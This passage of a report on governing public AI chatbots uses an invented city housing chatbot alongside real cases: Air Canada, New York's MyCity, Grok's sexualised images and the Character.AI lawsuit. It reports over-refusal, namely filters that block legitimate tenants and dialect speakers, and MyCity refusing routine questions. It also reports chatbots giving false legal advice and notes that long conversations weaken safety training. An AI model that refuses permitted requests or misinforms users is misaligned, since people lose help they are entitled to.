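Reviewers may also benefit from specific warnings. In an experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with an AI's help, and with the AI's help plus an explanation of its biases. The explanation made decisions fairer. Deciding parole is very different from reading about rent as a tenant, so the city can't assume the same effect.

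An organization can run its own trial at little cost. Suppose 400 volunteers receive a made-up eviction notice and a chatbot answer with the wrong date. Half also see a general warning, and half see a specific instruction. If 60 of the 200 people who see the warning end up with the right date, compared with 90 of the 200 who see the instruction, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about 2 in 1,000 trials if the two messages worked equally well. The instruction would be worth adding, but it would not be enough on its own, because more than half of the people who saw it would still have the wrong date.

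The trial needs a second part in which the chatbot's answer is correct. A frightening warning may lead people to reject good advice, and the city would miss this effect if it tested only wrong answers.

### Measures that cause harm of their own

Over-refusal is the most familiar example. Filters look accurate when testers report only the share of bad messages they catch, because that figure leaves out everyone who meant no harm. In this invented case, tenants send 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are abusive:

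| Filter setting | Abusive messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 2% | 900 | 1,980 |
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5% | 950 | 4,950 |

Even at the normal setting, more than two-thirds of blocked messages come from people with a legitimate request. The strict setting stops 50 more abusive messages but turns away 2,970 more tenants. The city can reduce this harm by giving blocked tenants a telephone number instead of an error message.

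Filters may also block harmless messages from some groups more often than others. A filter trained mostly on standard English can mistake dialect or slang for abuse. A Glaswegian tenant who writes "this damp is killing the weans" is worried about her children's health, but a crude filter may mistake her message for a death threat. Testers can check for this by writing 500 harmless messages in standard English, having speakers of a dialect rewrite them, and counting how many of each version the filter blocks. If it blocks 10 of the standard English messages and 30 of the dialect versions, dialect speakers are three times as likely to have a harmless message blocked.

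Overall refusal rates are a poor measure of unjustified refusals because they also include justified ones. The EBU's figure of 0.5% for news assistants, for example, doesn't separate the two. Testers have to decide beforehand which requests should be answered, and calculate the refusal rate from those alone.

Human review causes delay. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases took an average of 14.1 minutes per case, compared with four minutes for the court's lawyers. The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year. Reviewing that many would take about 7,050 hours at the assistants' pace and 2,000 at the lawyers'. For the 2,000 tenants a year who ask the city about eviction deadlines, review would take 470 hours at the assistants' pace and 133 at the lawyers'.

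The city can probably find 470 hours, but the waiting time depends on when the work happens. A tenant who asks on Friday evening and hears back on Monday has lost three of her 14 days. The city could review the most urgent questions first and immediately send her a holding reply, written by a lawyer, to tell her that the deadline may be as short as 14 days and where to get help at the weekend. A phone call would be better than waiting in any queue for someone with a court hearing the next morning.

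### Narrowing, withdrawing or not launching

Sometimes the city has no measure that addresses the worst harm, or only measures that cost more than the service is worth. It then has three options.

The city should narrow the service when the harm is concentrated in one kind of question or one group and the rest works well. Language is a common reason to do this. McElhinney and colleagues warn that models can get worse in less widely used languages in ways that a supplier's benchmarks don't show, for example by dropping a negation, so that "you do not have to leave" becomes "you have to leave". They say translation alone cannot fix a model that doesn't work in a language. If Somali speakers face much higher risks, the city could switch off the Somali version and connect them to an interpreter so that they aren't left without advice.

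The city should withdraw the chatbot when harm exceeds the limit set before launch and the city can't reduce it quickly, or when the city finds that the chatbot has misled people it can't warn. McElhinney and colleagues would also give affected communities the authority to make an organisation pause or stop a system. Pausing the chatbot until the city has investigated is a reasonable answer to the worry an official may have that a few angry tenants could deprive thousands of a useful service, provided that tenants have somewhere else to go in the meantime.

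The case for not launching a system is strongest when an error would be severe and irreversible and nobody could catch it in time. McElhinney and colleagues suggest agreeing on "red lines" with the people affected before the design is finished, such as a ban on using AI outputs for life-altering decisions. They also recommend talking to communities before presenting AI as an option, since people find it easier to reject an idea than a system somebody has already paid for.

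A small pilot keeps all three options open. The city could begin with one district and keep its telephone advisers, so that stopping the chatbot would leave tenants no worse off than before. Once the advisers have gone, withdrawing the chatbot would itself harm tenants, and officials will be tempted to keep a bad one because they have nothing to replace it with.

### Recording what remains

Whatever the city chooses, some risk will remain. The record should be specific enough for a stranger to challenge, for example:

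| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What can still happen? | A tenant believes a wrong deadline and loses her chance of a hearing |
| How often? | About two lost homes a year, if the new measures work as expected |
| Which measures are in place? | Expiry dates for guidance, deadline check, review of eviction answers, appeal line |
| What can they not reach? | Tenants who leave no number and never learn of the mistake |
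| Who accepted the risk? | The head of housing, after hearing from the tenants' union |
| What would reopen the decision? | Any home lost after a wrong answer, a new model version, or a change in eviction law |

An estimate that holds only "if the new measures work as expected" needs a date for checking whether they do. The city assumed that an appeal line would halve the harm, but a pilot might show that only one harmed tenant in five calls it in time. The city should then raise its estimate of the remaining harm in the record and go back to the first step, because the main weakness may now be that tenants don't know the line exists.

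## Dividing responsibility between providers and deployers

The head of housing can accept the remaining risk for the city, but she controls only part of what produces it. The model company can release a new version without asking her, and it has never seen the leaflets on the city's server. The city and the company should agree before launch on who does what, because after an eviction each will have a reason to blame the other.

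Deployers can cause upstream failures, and providers can sometimes foresee downstream harm better than their customers can, so it does not work to hold providers responsible only for the former and deployers only for the latter. The city, for example, caused an upstream failure when it left the old leaflet in the guidance. Now suppose that 40 advice services use the same model, and their error reports show that people rarely check the dates it gives them. The provider then knows more about over-reliance than the city, which sees only its own tenants.

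It is more useful to ask who can see a fault at each link in the chain, who can change it and who pays:

| Link | Who can see a fault | Who can change it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | The model company; the city only by testing from outside | The model company | The model company, which spreads the cost over all its customers |
| New model version | The model company before release, the city afterwards | The model company; the city only if it can stay on the old version | The model company for the update, the city for retesting |
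| Guidance and search | The city | The city | The city |
| Filter | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | The city, through a licence or staff time |
| Housing officer's review | The city | The city | The city |
| What the tenant does with the answer | The city, if it asks tenants | The city, through the page design and the telephone line | The city |
| Loss of a home | The tenant, her advisers and the court | The court, or the city if it acts early | The tenant first, then anyone whom a court holds liable |

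The tenant bears the largest loss and can change almost nothing. The table also shows where one organisation has to pass information to the other. The city may notice that a new version is worse in Somali, but only the model company can retrain it, and the company may never find out unless the city reports the problem.

### What an Australian trial of Copilot shows about control

In the first half of 2024, Australian government agencies trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook and can draw on an organisation's own files. The Digital Transformation Agency evaluated the trial and advised agencies to set up their information systems, permissions and processes so they could use such tools safely.

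Copilot can search any file that the staff member using it is allowed to open, so permissions matter. If an agency has left a folder of personnel files open to everyone, the mistake may do no harm for years because nobody looks there. Once staff can ask Copilot about a colleague, its answer may include information from those files. Copilot would be working as Microsoft designed it, and only the agency could have restricted access to the folder.

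Agencies could also decide who got the assistant, how to train users and which tasks not to use it for, but they couldn't retrain the underlying model or set Microsoft's release schedule. The evaluation is a poor guide to how well Copilot performs today, because it relied heavily on staff's reports about their own work and the product has changed since. The division of control has changed much less, because it comes from buying a finished product that Microsoft runs.

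### Governing models or governing uses

Policymakers disagree about whether rules should focus mainly on providers or deployers. Some want to govern models by requiring providers to test them before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and limit who can obtain their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others want to govern uses, starting with who could be harmed by a particular service.

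The case for governing models is strongest when nobody downstream will act responsibly. A man who wants fake nude pictures of a colleague will not take precautions to protect her, and he wrongs her as soon as he creates them. The developer also has more expertise than most of its customers, and its fixes to the model reach all of them.

Critics reply that determined abusers can get around the safeguards or switch to a model without them, while honest users still face the restrictions. They also point out that developers can't predict every use. For example, people have long conversations that weaken a model's safety training, but its developers may have tested mostly short ones. American car makers have had to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where a contract forbids it, and critics want similar planning for the misuse of AI.

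The case for governing uses is strongest when several failures combine to cause harm. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, broken levees were only part of the reason nearly 1,400 people died. Weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed. The authorities later built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but better levees don't repair public services or other infrastructure. Similarly, a perfect language model would not give the man without internet access anyone to phone.

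Governing uses also has a weakness, because it depends on thousands of deployers, many of them small. A village council may have nobody who can test a chatbot, and it can't repair the model if it finds a fault. Both approaches tend to let organisations judge their own work. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study regulation, write that a regulatory task may require independence, expertise, the capacity to do the work, and representation of the people concerned. Companies usually have the expertise and capacity, but they are not independent and represent few people beyond those with a financial stake.

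The tasks should therefore be divided separately for each harm, rather than all assigned to providers or all to deployers. In 2024, the White House obtained voluntary commitments that divided the work of tackling sexual images made or shared without consent. Model developers promised to test their models for such images and to remove nude pictures from some training data. Payment companies promised to help cut off businesses that sell the images, GitHub to ban software designed to make them, and Microsoft to try removing copies from Bing's search results when victims reported them. These promises show how the work can be divided, but not whether every company did its part. Charities that work with victims can also help by identifying images that an engineer would not recognise as abuse.

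Safeguards against sexual images of real people should start with the model. For wrong answers about eviction deadlines, they should start with the service, because the correct deadline depends on local law and the damage depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake.

### Who should investigate bias

Responsibility for bias is harder to assign to one organisation, because what counts as fair depends on the setting and a general-purpose model is used in many settings. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore specifies what each party should find out instead of what result it must achieve.

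Raman and colleagues argue that providers should study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Providers that don't do this research themselves should at least disclose enough for outsiders to do it. Raman and colleagues also question the common assumption that a developer can ensure fairness by cleaning up the training data, because researchers still know little about how such choices affect people later. Even if a company balances the number of men and women in its data, a care summary generated by its model might still leave out more of the women's illnesses.

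Deployers are closer than providers to the people affected. Raman and colleagues propose that deployers disclose information about their users and how they personalise the system, and that they evaluate it at three levels. For example, at the model level, a speech recognition program makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English. At the system level, those mistakes could enter a court transcript and affect a judgment. At the level of society, many such transcripts could widen existing inequality in the courts. The program's provider can measure its error rate but can't see how a judge uses the transcript.

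This division makes sense when a city buys a model. The company can explain what it changed between two versions and how each performed in Somali, and the city can find out whether Somali-speaking tenants miss more deadlines. But sharing this information doesn't by itself compensate anyone who was harmed. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability and can cause harm if it reveals sensitive information.

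Privacy law has sometimes given deployers a reason not to test for bias, because testing can require protected data about ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened an exception to these protections. The exception doesn't require deployers to test, but it now lets them use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

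### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act and postponed many of its duties. The Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If the city were in the EU, being based in America would not exempt a model company from the Act.

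Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and tell organisations that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures.

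Most of a deployer's duties apply when a use is "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting job applications and scoring exams as examples. A deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep logs and watch for problems. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant. That duty could cover an outdated leaflet fed into a high-risk system.

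Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe:

- how, how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what specific harm those people could suffer
- who will oversee the system
- what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

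These questions are almost entirely about downstream harm. Most of the evidence on whether safeguards work has to come from the provider, so a deployer that receives no test results could complete the assessment without knowing how often the system fails.

Article 27 would probably not apply to the housing chatbot. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, but the chatbot only explains the rules. The article would probably apply if the city let the chatbot decide who gets emergency rent support. The legal category depends more on a system's purpose than on the damage a mistake can do, even though a wrong eviction deadline may harm a tenant more than a wrong decision about a small benefit.

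Even a high-risk system would not yet need the assessment. These are the main duties as they stand in December 2026:

| Duty | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Documentation for general-purpose models | Model providers | Applies; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
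| Making sure people know they are talking to an AI | System providers | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | System providers | Applies; the extra time for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, including Article 27 | Providers and deployers | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
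| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities have even longer, until August 2030, if the system is already on the market when the rules start and its design doesn't change significantly. The deadlines were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

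The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a draft questionnaire for Article 27 of the AI Act, open for comment until 15 January 2027. A city can voluntarily answer the same questions about a chatbot that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk.

The new ban on sexual images sets different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by supplying a system meant for making such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them on purpose. An advertising agency whose image generator produces a nude by accident has therefore not broken the ban, but the company that supplied the generator without reasonable safeguards may have.

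The city may also have more duties than it expects, because it can be both a provider and a deployer. It is probably the provider of the chatbot, though not of the model, because it combined the model with its own guidance and filter and offers the result under its own name. The city would then have to make clear to tenants that they are talking to an AI. An organisation that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one also becomes its provider. The original supplier must then give the organisation documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the system, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

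### Responsibility inside the provider

"The provider" may be a company with thousands of staff, and a duty that belongs to all of them may get no one's attention. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, asks providers to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets this part of the code, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. The city could copy the arrangement on a smaller scale:

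| Responsibility | At a model company | At the city |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervising how the organisation manages risk | A committee of the board | A committee of councillors |
| Ownership: managing the risk itself | The executives who run research and products | The head of housing |
| Support and monitoring: helping the owners and checking on them | A chief risk officer who does not run a product | A risk manager outside the housing department |
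| Assurance: establishing whether the arrangement works | Internal or external auditors | The city's auditor |

The roles conflict if one person holds several. A head of product who is responsible for a risk and also reports on it to the board has a reason to understate it. The code also requires providers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, since a risk officer who can't run a test has to rely on what the product team tells her.

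The arrangement covers only large-scale, systemic risks, so nobody at the model company has to be responsible for the risk that a tenant gets the wrong deadline. Before it signs, the city should get the name of the person at the company who handles wrong legal information.

### How courts have divided liability

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but those fines don't compensate the people harmed. Compensation depends on liability law, and courts are still working out how it applies to AI.

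Deployers can expect to be held responsible for what their chatbots say. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. The airline chose to put the chatbot on its website, and customers had no reason to trust the chatbot less than the rest of the site.

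Suppliers may be liable along with their customers. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a supplier could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the claim as a group. If the court's reasoning on liability holds, the company that sold Sarah her scoring tool could face a claim alongside her employer.

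If a chatbot is legally a product, its manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother's claims over her son's death to proceed against Google and Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let the mother argue that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the claims or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

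That distinction between design and content would make it hard to bring a wrong deadline under product liability, because the mistake is in the chatbot's text. A page that lets a tenant leave without learning that she hasn't applied for rent support looks more like a design defect. OpenAI also won a case over content in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who had sued for defamation over a false accusation in ChatGPT's output. The court noted the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the user who received the accusation had not believed it, so the case differs from that of a tenant who believed her chatbot.

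In the EU, software will count as a product under a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A tenant who loses a rented flat may not have suffered any of these, so she might have to sue the city for negligence under national law and prove it was at fault. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt.

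### Contract terms for a deployer

Neither regulation nor liability law fully covers a service like the housing chatbot, so the city has to set out much of the division of responsibility in its contract with the model company. The European Union will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information, technical access and help the suppliers give. The city can ask for the same now. Its contract needs at least four terms.

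The city should ask the company for test results by language and by type of question, since an overall score is of little use. It should also ask for the model's known failures and the exact version tested. Martino Lena notes that safety claims depend on choices that providers don't have to disclose, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The contract should therefore require the company to explain what it counted as a pass and why it stopped testing when it did.

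**Notice of model changes.** The company should give the city at least 60 days' notice of a new version, a description of the changes, and the right to stay on the old version until the city finishes its own tests. The term should also cover changes to the company's filters and standing instructions, which can alter answers just as much. If the company has to make an urgent security repair, it can give notice the same day, and the city can send eviction questions to an adviser until it has retested.

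The company should tell the city within two working days about any fault that could affect the city's tenants, including faults that other customers discovered. A tenant may have 14 days to object to an eviction, so a monthly summary could arrive after she has lost her chance. The law may not require these reports. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. In return, the city should promise to report the faults it finds, since the company can't repair faults it doesn't know about.

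**Audit rights.** The city should be free to test the model without warning, bring in outside testers and share the results with tenants' groups and regulators. It also needs access to its chatbot's conversation records, with privacy protections, so that it can find everyone who received a wrong answer. Most cities would gain little from access to the model's weights because they have nobody to examine them.

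A single city may be too small a customer to get all this, but several cities could buy together or publish one set of terms and invite companies to compete on them. If no supplier will give notice of changes, the city can still run its deadline questions every night and switch off eviction answers when the results get worse. If it can't get the conversation records from any supplier, it should keep eviction questions away from the chatbot, because it couldn't find the tenants the chatbot had misinformed.

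## Tracing an incident from the person harmed back to its cause

The conversation records the city gets under its contract are useful only if someone studies them. After launch, the city needs to notice when its safeguards get worse or when tenants become worse off. When a tenant is harmed, someone has to trace the harm to its cause, which could be a wrong answer, a closed telephone line or something unrelated to the chatbot.

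### What to monitor after launch

Before launch, the city could test only with questions it had collected or written, but afterwards it can count what happens to real tenants. The first two rows below concern safeguards, and the rest concern people.

| What to count | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers in a random sample of conversations, graded every week | A safeguard that has got worse | Rare faults, or faults that affect a small group |
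| Blocked messages and answers, with a sample checked by hand | Over-refusal, or a new kind of abuse | Faulty answers that the filter let through |
| Complaints per 1,000 conversations, by topic and language | Faults that tenants notice | Losses that nobody connects with the chatbot |
| Appeals: how many, how long they take, how many succeed | Whether redress works | Tenants who don't know they can appeal |
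| People who drop out, including former callers who never try the chatbot | Exclusion and confusion | Whether someone left because they already had their answer |

Any of these numbers can improve for a bad reason. Complaints fall when the answers get better, but they also fall when the city moves the complaints form to a page few people visit. To tell the difference, the city could call 50 randomly chosen tenants a month, ask how things turned out, and check how many of those who had a problem complained.

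The city also has to decide what to divide each number by. In New York City, auditors and the agency that ran the MyCity chatbot argued at length about this. The chatbot answered questions from business owners and later from the general public. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), people asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of its answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the agency put it at about 2.25% of all answers. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot's answers were faulty, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating, and someone who leaves none may still have received a wrong answer.

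The agency also claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate, but it had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. When the auditors divided by questions asked, they got rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. For example, if people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 950 of them, and 905 get an accurate answer, the accuracy rate is about 95% of recorded questions but 90.5% of all questions.

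One of the agency's weekly reports described a more useful check, in which staff found that the chatbot had not answered 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. But the agency's August report listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some by asking the same question twice.

### When to carry out a new assessment

Some events should trigger a new assessment whatever the numbers look like:

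- The supplier changes the model, the filter or the standing instructions.
- The law changes, or the city adds guidance on a new topic.
- A new group of people starts using the service, or people use it for a new purpose.
- Someone loses a home after a wrong answer.

The assessment should come before the change if the organisation controls the timing. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that when Ofcom, the UK's online regulator, began investigating sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok on the social network X, one of its questions was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. New York made such a change in March 2025, when it expanded MyCity from business questions to city services in general, which brought in new users with new questions.

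Other triggers are numerical, and the city has to allow for chance when it sets them. In the event tree, 0.6% of answers were faulty and reached a tenant. If staff grade 500 answers a week, they should expect to find about three such answers. They would find eight or more by chance in only about one week in 85, so eight is a reasonable limit. If the true rate tripled to 1.8%, staff would find at least eight in about two weeks out of three, and the city would probably notice within a fortnight. With a smaller sample, staff would take longer to detect the same change.

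### Five steps of an investigation

1. **Establish the harm.** Find out what the person lost and when. An investigator who starts with a list of faulty answers would never find the tenant who misread a correct one.
2. **Recover the output.** Save its exact words, the model version, the documents that the search retrieved and the filter's decision. Asking the question again is a poor substitute, because the answer may have changed.
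3. **Find which safeguards should have acted.** For each one, establish whether it existed, whether the output reached it and what happened there.
4. **Ask whether the harm would have happened with a sound output.** If it would, the main cause lies elsewhere.
5. **Repair both ends.** Put things right for the person, look for others in the same position, fix the safeguard and test the fix.

For the third step, Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, provide a useful checklist. They identify six points in a conversation at which a safeguard can act. Here is their list applied to the old leaflet with the 30-day deadline:

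| Point | What the investigator asks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | Did the system understand the question? | Yes |
| Intent matching | Should an approved reply have replaced the model's answer? | The city had written none for eviction deadlines |
| Content generation | Did the model have the right source? | No, the search returned the old leaflet |
| Automated review | Did the filter check the date? | No, it checks only for abuse and personal data |
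| Human review | Did the housing officer see the answer? | No, because the filter had not flagged it |
| Presentation | Did the page tell the tenant to check the date on her notice? | No |

An investigator who stopped at the leaflet would have found the cause of the wrong answer but missed four other places where the city could have caught it.

The fourth step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The tenant objected on day 20, believing that she had until day 30. If her papers were ready on day 5 and she waited because of that belief, the right date would probably have saved her hearing. If she was in hospital until day 19, she would have missed the real deadline anyway. The city can ask her why she objected when she did, and the dates on her documents may support her account. The city has to replace the leaflet in either case, but if she was in hospital,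 a lawyer who can explain her hospital stay to the court is probably her best hope.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later a return flight, applied within the 90 days and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

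The harm in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was easy to measure. The Civil Resolution Tribunal compared what Moffatt had paid with the bereavement fare and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02. (The two ticket prices it lists add up to C$10 more than the total it used, so the award was probably C$10 too low.) The chatbot's output was also easy to recover, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot.

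There were at least two chances to catch the mistake. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the link helped only passengers who read the page and noticed the contradiction. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and learned from an employee that each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for it.

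Moffatt would probably have lost nothing if the answer had been correct. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Air Canada admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt waited another year for the ruling, and the airline said it would comply, according to The Washington Post's *Canada airline to pay customer after chatbot gave false information*. The decision mentions no search for other passengers who had read the same instructions. Some of them may have given up after the first refusal.

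The chatbot in this case may not have used generative AI, although people often cite the case as an example of generative AI making something up, and Stanley and Lettie include it in their collection of 52 incidents. An airline spokesperson told National Magazine (*Proving AI's misrepresentation*) that the company had built the chatbot before generative AI was available, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. Older chatbots usually choose from replies that people have written, so someone at the airline may have written the misleading sentence. If so, the airline could fix the mistake by editing that sentence, whereas a generative model could have produced the same mistake in many different wordings.

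### New York City's MyCity chatbot

MyCity is the real case most similar to the housing chatbot. New York launched it in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service and information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. An official later cited Air Canada's chatbot as an example of what "can't happen to government".

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, found that New York City's AI chatbot was telling businesses that illegal practices were allowed. The chatbot said employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for vouchers.

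A tenants' lawyer then asked the chatbot whether tenants could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and took a screenshot when it said no. The reporters asked it the same question twice, in the same words, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer got. Without the screenshot, nobody outside the city government could have shown what the chatbot had told the lawyer.

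The city's safeguards clearly failed, but The Markup and the auditors do not identify anyone who suffered harm as a result. The people most at risk were workers, customers and tenants, who had no reason to know that an employer or landlord had consulted a chatbot. A waiter whose boss started keeping some of the tips would blame the boss. To establish harm, an investigator would have to contact the businesses that had asked about tips, but the city had made them difficult to find. An official told the city council that the city recorded the questions but no information that could identify users, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). This protected users' privacy but prevented the city from warning them individually, though it could still have written to every restaurant in New York to explain the law on tips.

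The city's repairs were mainly to the chatbot. The city improved some answers, appeared to limit the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and added a notice telling people not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered "Yes". By 2025, it was also refusing questions it should have answered, such as those about rubbish collection.

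The auditors found that whether someone got help could depend on small differences in wording. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed one when they moved the word "kid" to the end. They warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language, and recommended structured tests to find such faults. The agency replied that it already ran such tests, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

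In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. The notice that replaced it said the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. An employer who was still keeping tips on the chatbot's advice would not have learned from the notice that the advice was wrong.

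### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The German broadcaster DW reported about three million such images in less than two weeks, including tens of thousands that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a count by the New York Times and the CCDH of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

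The two totals differ greatly in size but work out to similar daily averages, more than 214,000 images for the first and 200,000 for the second. Neither total gives the number of people in the images, which an assessor needs to judge the scope of the harm. One of those people was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, who said in a video on X that Grok had undressed her without her consent.

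The fourth step is quick here. If the model had refused the request, as it should have, the image would not exist and the person in it would not have been wronged. Posting the images on X then added to the harm, so the investigator has to examine the safeguards against both making and spreading them. The model could have refused the request, a filter could have checked the finished image, and X's moderators could have removed the post.

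X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers and then announced further measures under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. The first step may have reduced the number of images, but it did nothing for a woman whose abuser had a subscription. A European Commission official said the measures had not convinced the Commission. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. Stopping a model from making new images does not remove the old ones, so the repair has to include finding and deleting them.

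Several regulators took up the case. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X said three days later that it had introduced safeguards. On 26 January, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating, according to the law firm CMS (*Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*). The latest official news on the Ofcom case came on 14 October 2026 (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*), nine months after the investigation began, which is a long wait for anyone in the images who relied on regulators alone.

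### A lawsuit over a user's suicide

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son earlier that year. This is the Florida case whose legal rulings appear in the discussion of liability. It is much harder to investigate than a wrong fare, and accounts of it often present the mother's allegations as facts. An investigator should keep a record like this one:

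| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The boy used Character.AI and died by suicide in February 2024 | Not in dispute |
| He became dependent on its characters and withdrew from ordinary life | Alleged in the lawsuit |
| The companies knew of the dangers to children and failed to protect them | Alleged in the lawsuit |
| The conversations contributed to his death | Alleged in the lawsuit |
| The app could count as a product for claims about its design | A judge's ruling on a question of law, May 2025 |

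The judge made that ruling before any trial. At that stage, an American court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore doesn't establish what happened. Because the parties settled, no jury will decide whether the allegations were true.

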